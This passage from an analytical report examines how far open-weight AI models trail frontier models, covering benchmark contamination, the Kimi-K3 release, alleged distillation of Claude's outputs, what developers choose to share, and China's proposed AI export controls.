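Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK result, and Epoch produced the two later estimates itself. Because the tests differ, these results don't establish that the overall lag grew after May.

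The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on those that keep their data private. Open models may have been tuned to the public tests, or their training data may have contained the questions. Either would make the usual estimates of the lag too short.

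A single release can change the gap a lot. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the independent ranking is better evidence, but both suggest that an open-weight model can come close to the leaders for a time.

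### Whether followers catch up by copying outputs

A trailing developer can train its model on a leader's answers, a method called distillation, without access to the leader's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is accurate, these companies considered Claude's outputs valuable, but the accusation doesn't establish how much their models improved as a result.

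Training on a model's answers alone may transfer only part of its ability. When Liang and colleagues combined specialist models, training on the specialists' written answers recovered far less of their gains than training that also used their probabilities. A rival who pays for ordinary access gets little more than the answers. But the model being trained in that study was already nearly as good as the specialists, and a much weaker model might learn more from plain text.

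Distillation also can't start until the leader gives outsiders access, and the follower then needs time to collect answers, train and test. So distillation alone can shorten a follower's lag but not remove it. But a follower that copied mathematical skill from one leader and software engineering skill from another could in principle end up with a better combination of skills than either leader has.

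If distillation were the main reason that followers stay close, they should be furthest behind where leaders restrict their answers. Open-weight models do trail by longer in cybersecurity, where Anthropic uses classifiers to screen requests, than on the whole index. But the lag is just as long for questions about flat-pack furniture, which nobody restricts. Perhaps the leaders improve faster at some things than at others.

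A better test would be to measure the followers' lag after a leader blocks the accounts they use to copy its model. If the lag then grew only in the subjects they had been copying, distillation would be the likely reason it had been smaller.

### Shared parts or similar spending and methods

The top developers stay close in capability without using each other's weights. They use similar network designs, train on much of the same public text, can hire each other's staff, and spend enormous amounts on computing. These factors probably explain most of the closeness, which would remain even if nobody shared another tool or model.

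Sharing partly explains why leading systems have similar scores, because their common designs came from published research. But a published design isn't a reusable component. Three companies could each build a unified system from the same paper and get similar scores.

Followers depend on shared parts more directly. A small company can fine-tune Kimi-K3's weights and may then come within months of the leaders in its own subject without training a general model. The developers of the best open-weight models, however, have to train large models themselves. They seem to stay close to the leaders through some mixture of published methods, distillation and their own research, but nobody has measured the proportions.

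Downloads of MCP's software kits grew roughly eightfold in the year to November 2026, but open-weight models did not get any closer to the leaders on Epoch's index during the first six months of that period. This counts against the idea that common interfaces such as MCP quickly narrow the gap between models. It is weaker evidence about the gap between complete systems, because many of the index's benchmarks give models few outside tools. Researchers could measure the effect of sharing by comparing a leading model with an open-weight one, first with no tools or skills and then with the same full set, to see how much the gap changes.

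### Developers choose what to share

Leaders can share components without giving up their lead. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scores 140.8 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, and kept the weights private. The open model raised the minimum capability available to everyone else, but it was about eight months of progress behind GPT-5.

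A company can also stop sharing, so the gap between open-weight and closed models partly depends on business decisions. Meta released the weights of LLaMA but offers its newer Muse Spark model only through paid or controlled access. In Epoch's May data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Muse Spark scored 155.1, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model listed, scored 151.6. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the gap would have fallen from about 8 points to about 4 without any technical progress.

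Governments can also influence these decisions. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

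This matters for the floor because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Under the draft, a foreign hospital could keep using the weights it had downloaded and send requests to a newer Chinese model that stayed closed. But it couldn't inspect that model, fine-tune it on its own computers or keep it if the supplier withdrew the service. If developers stopped releasing new weights, the best open-weight model would fall about 14 points further behind each year at the recent rate of progress.
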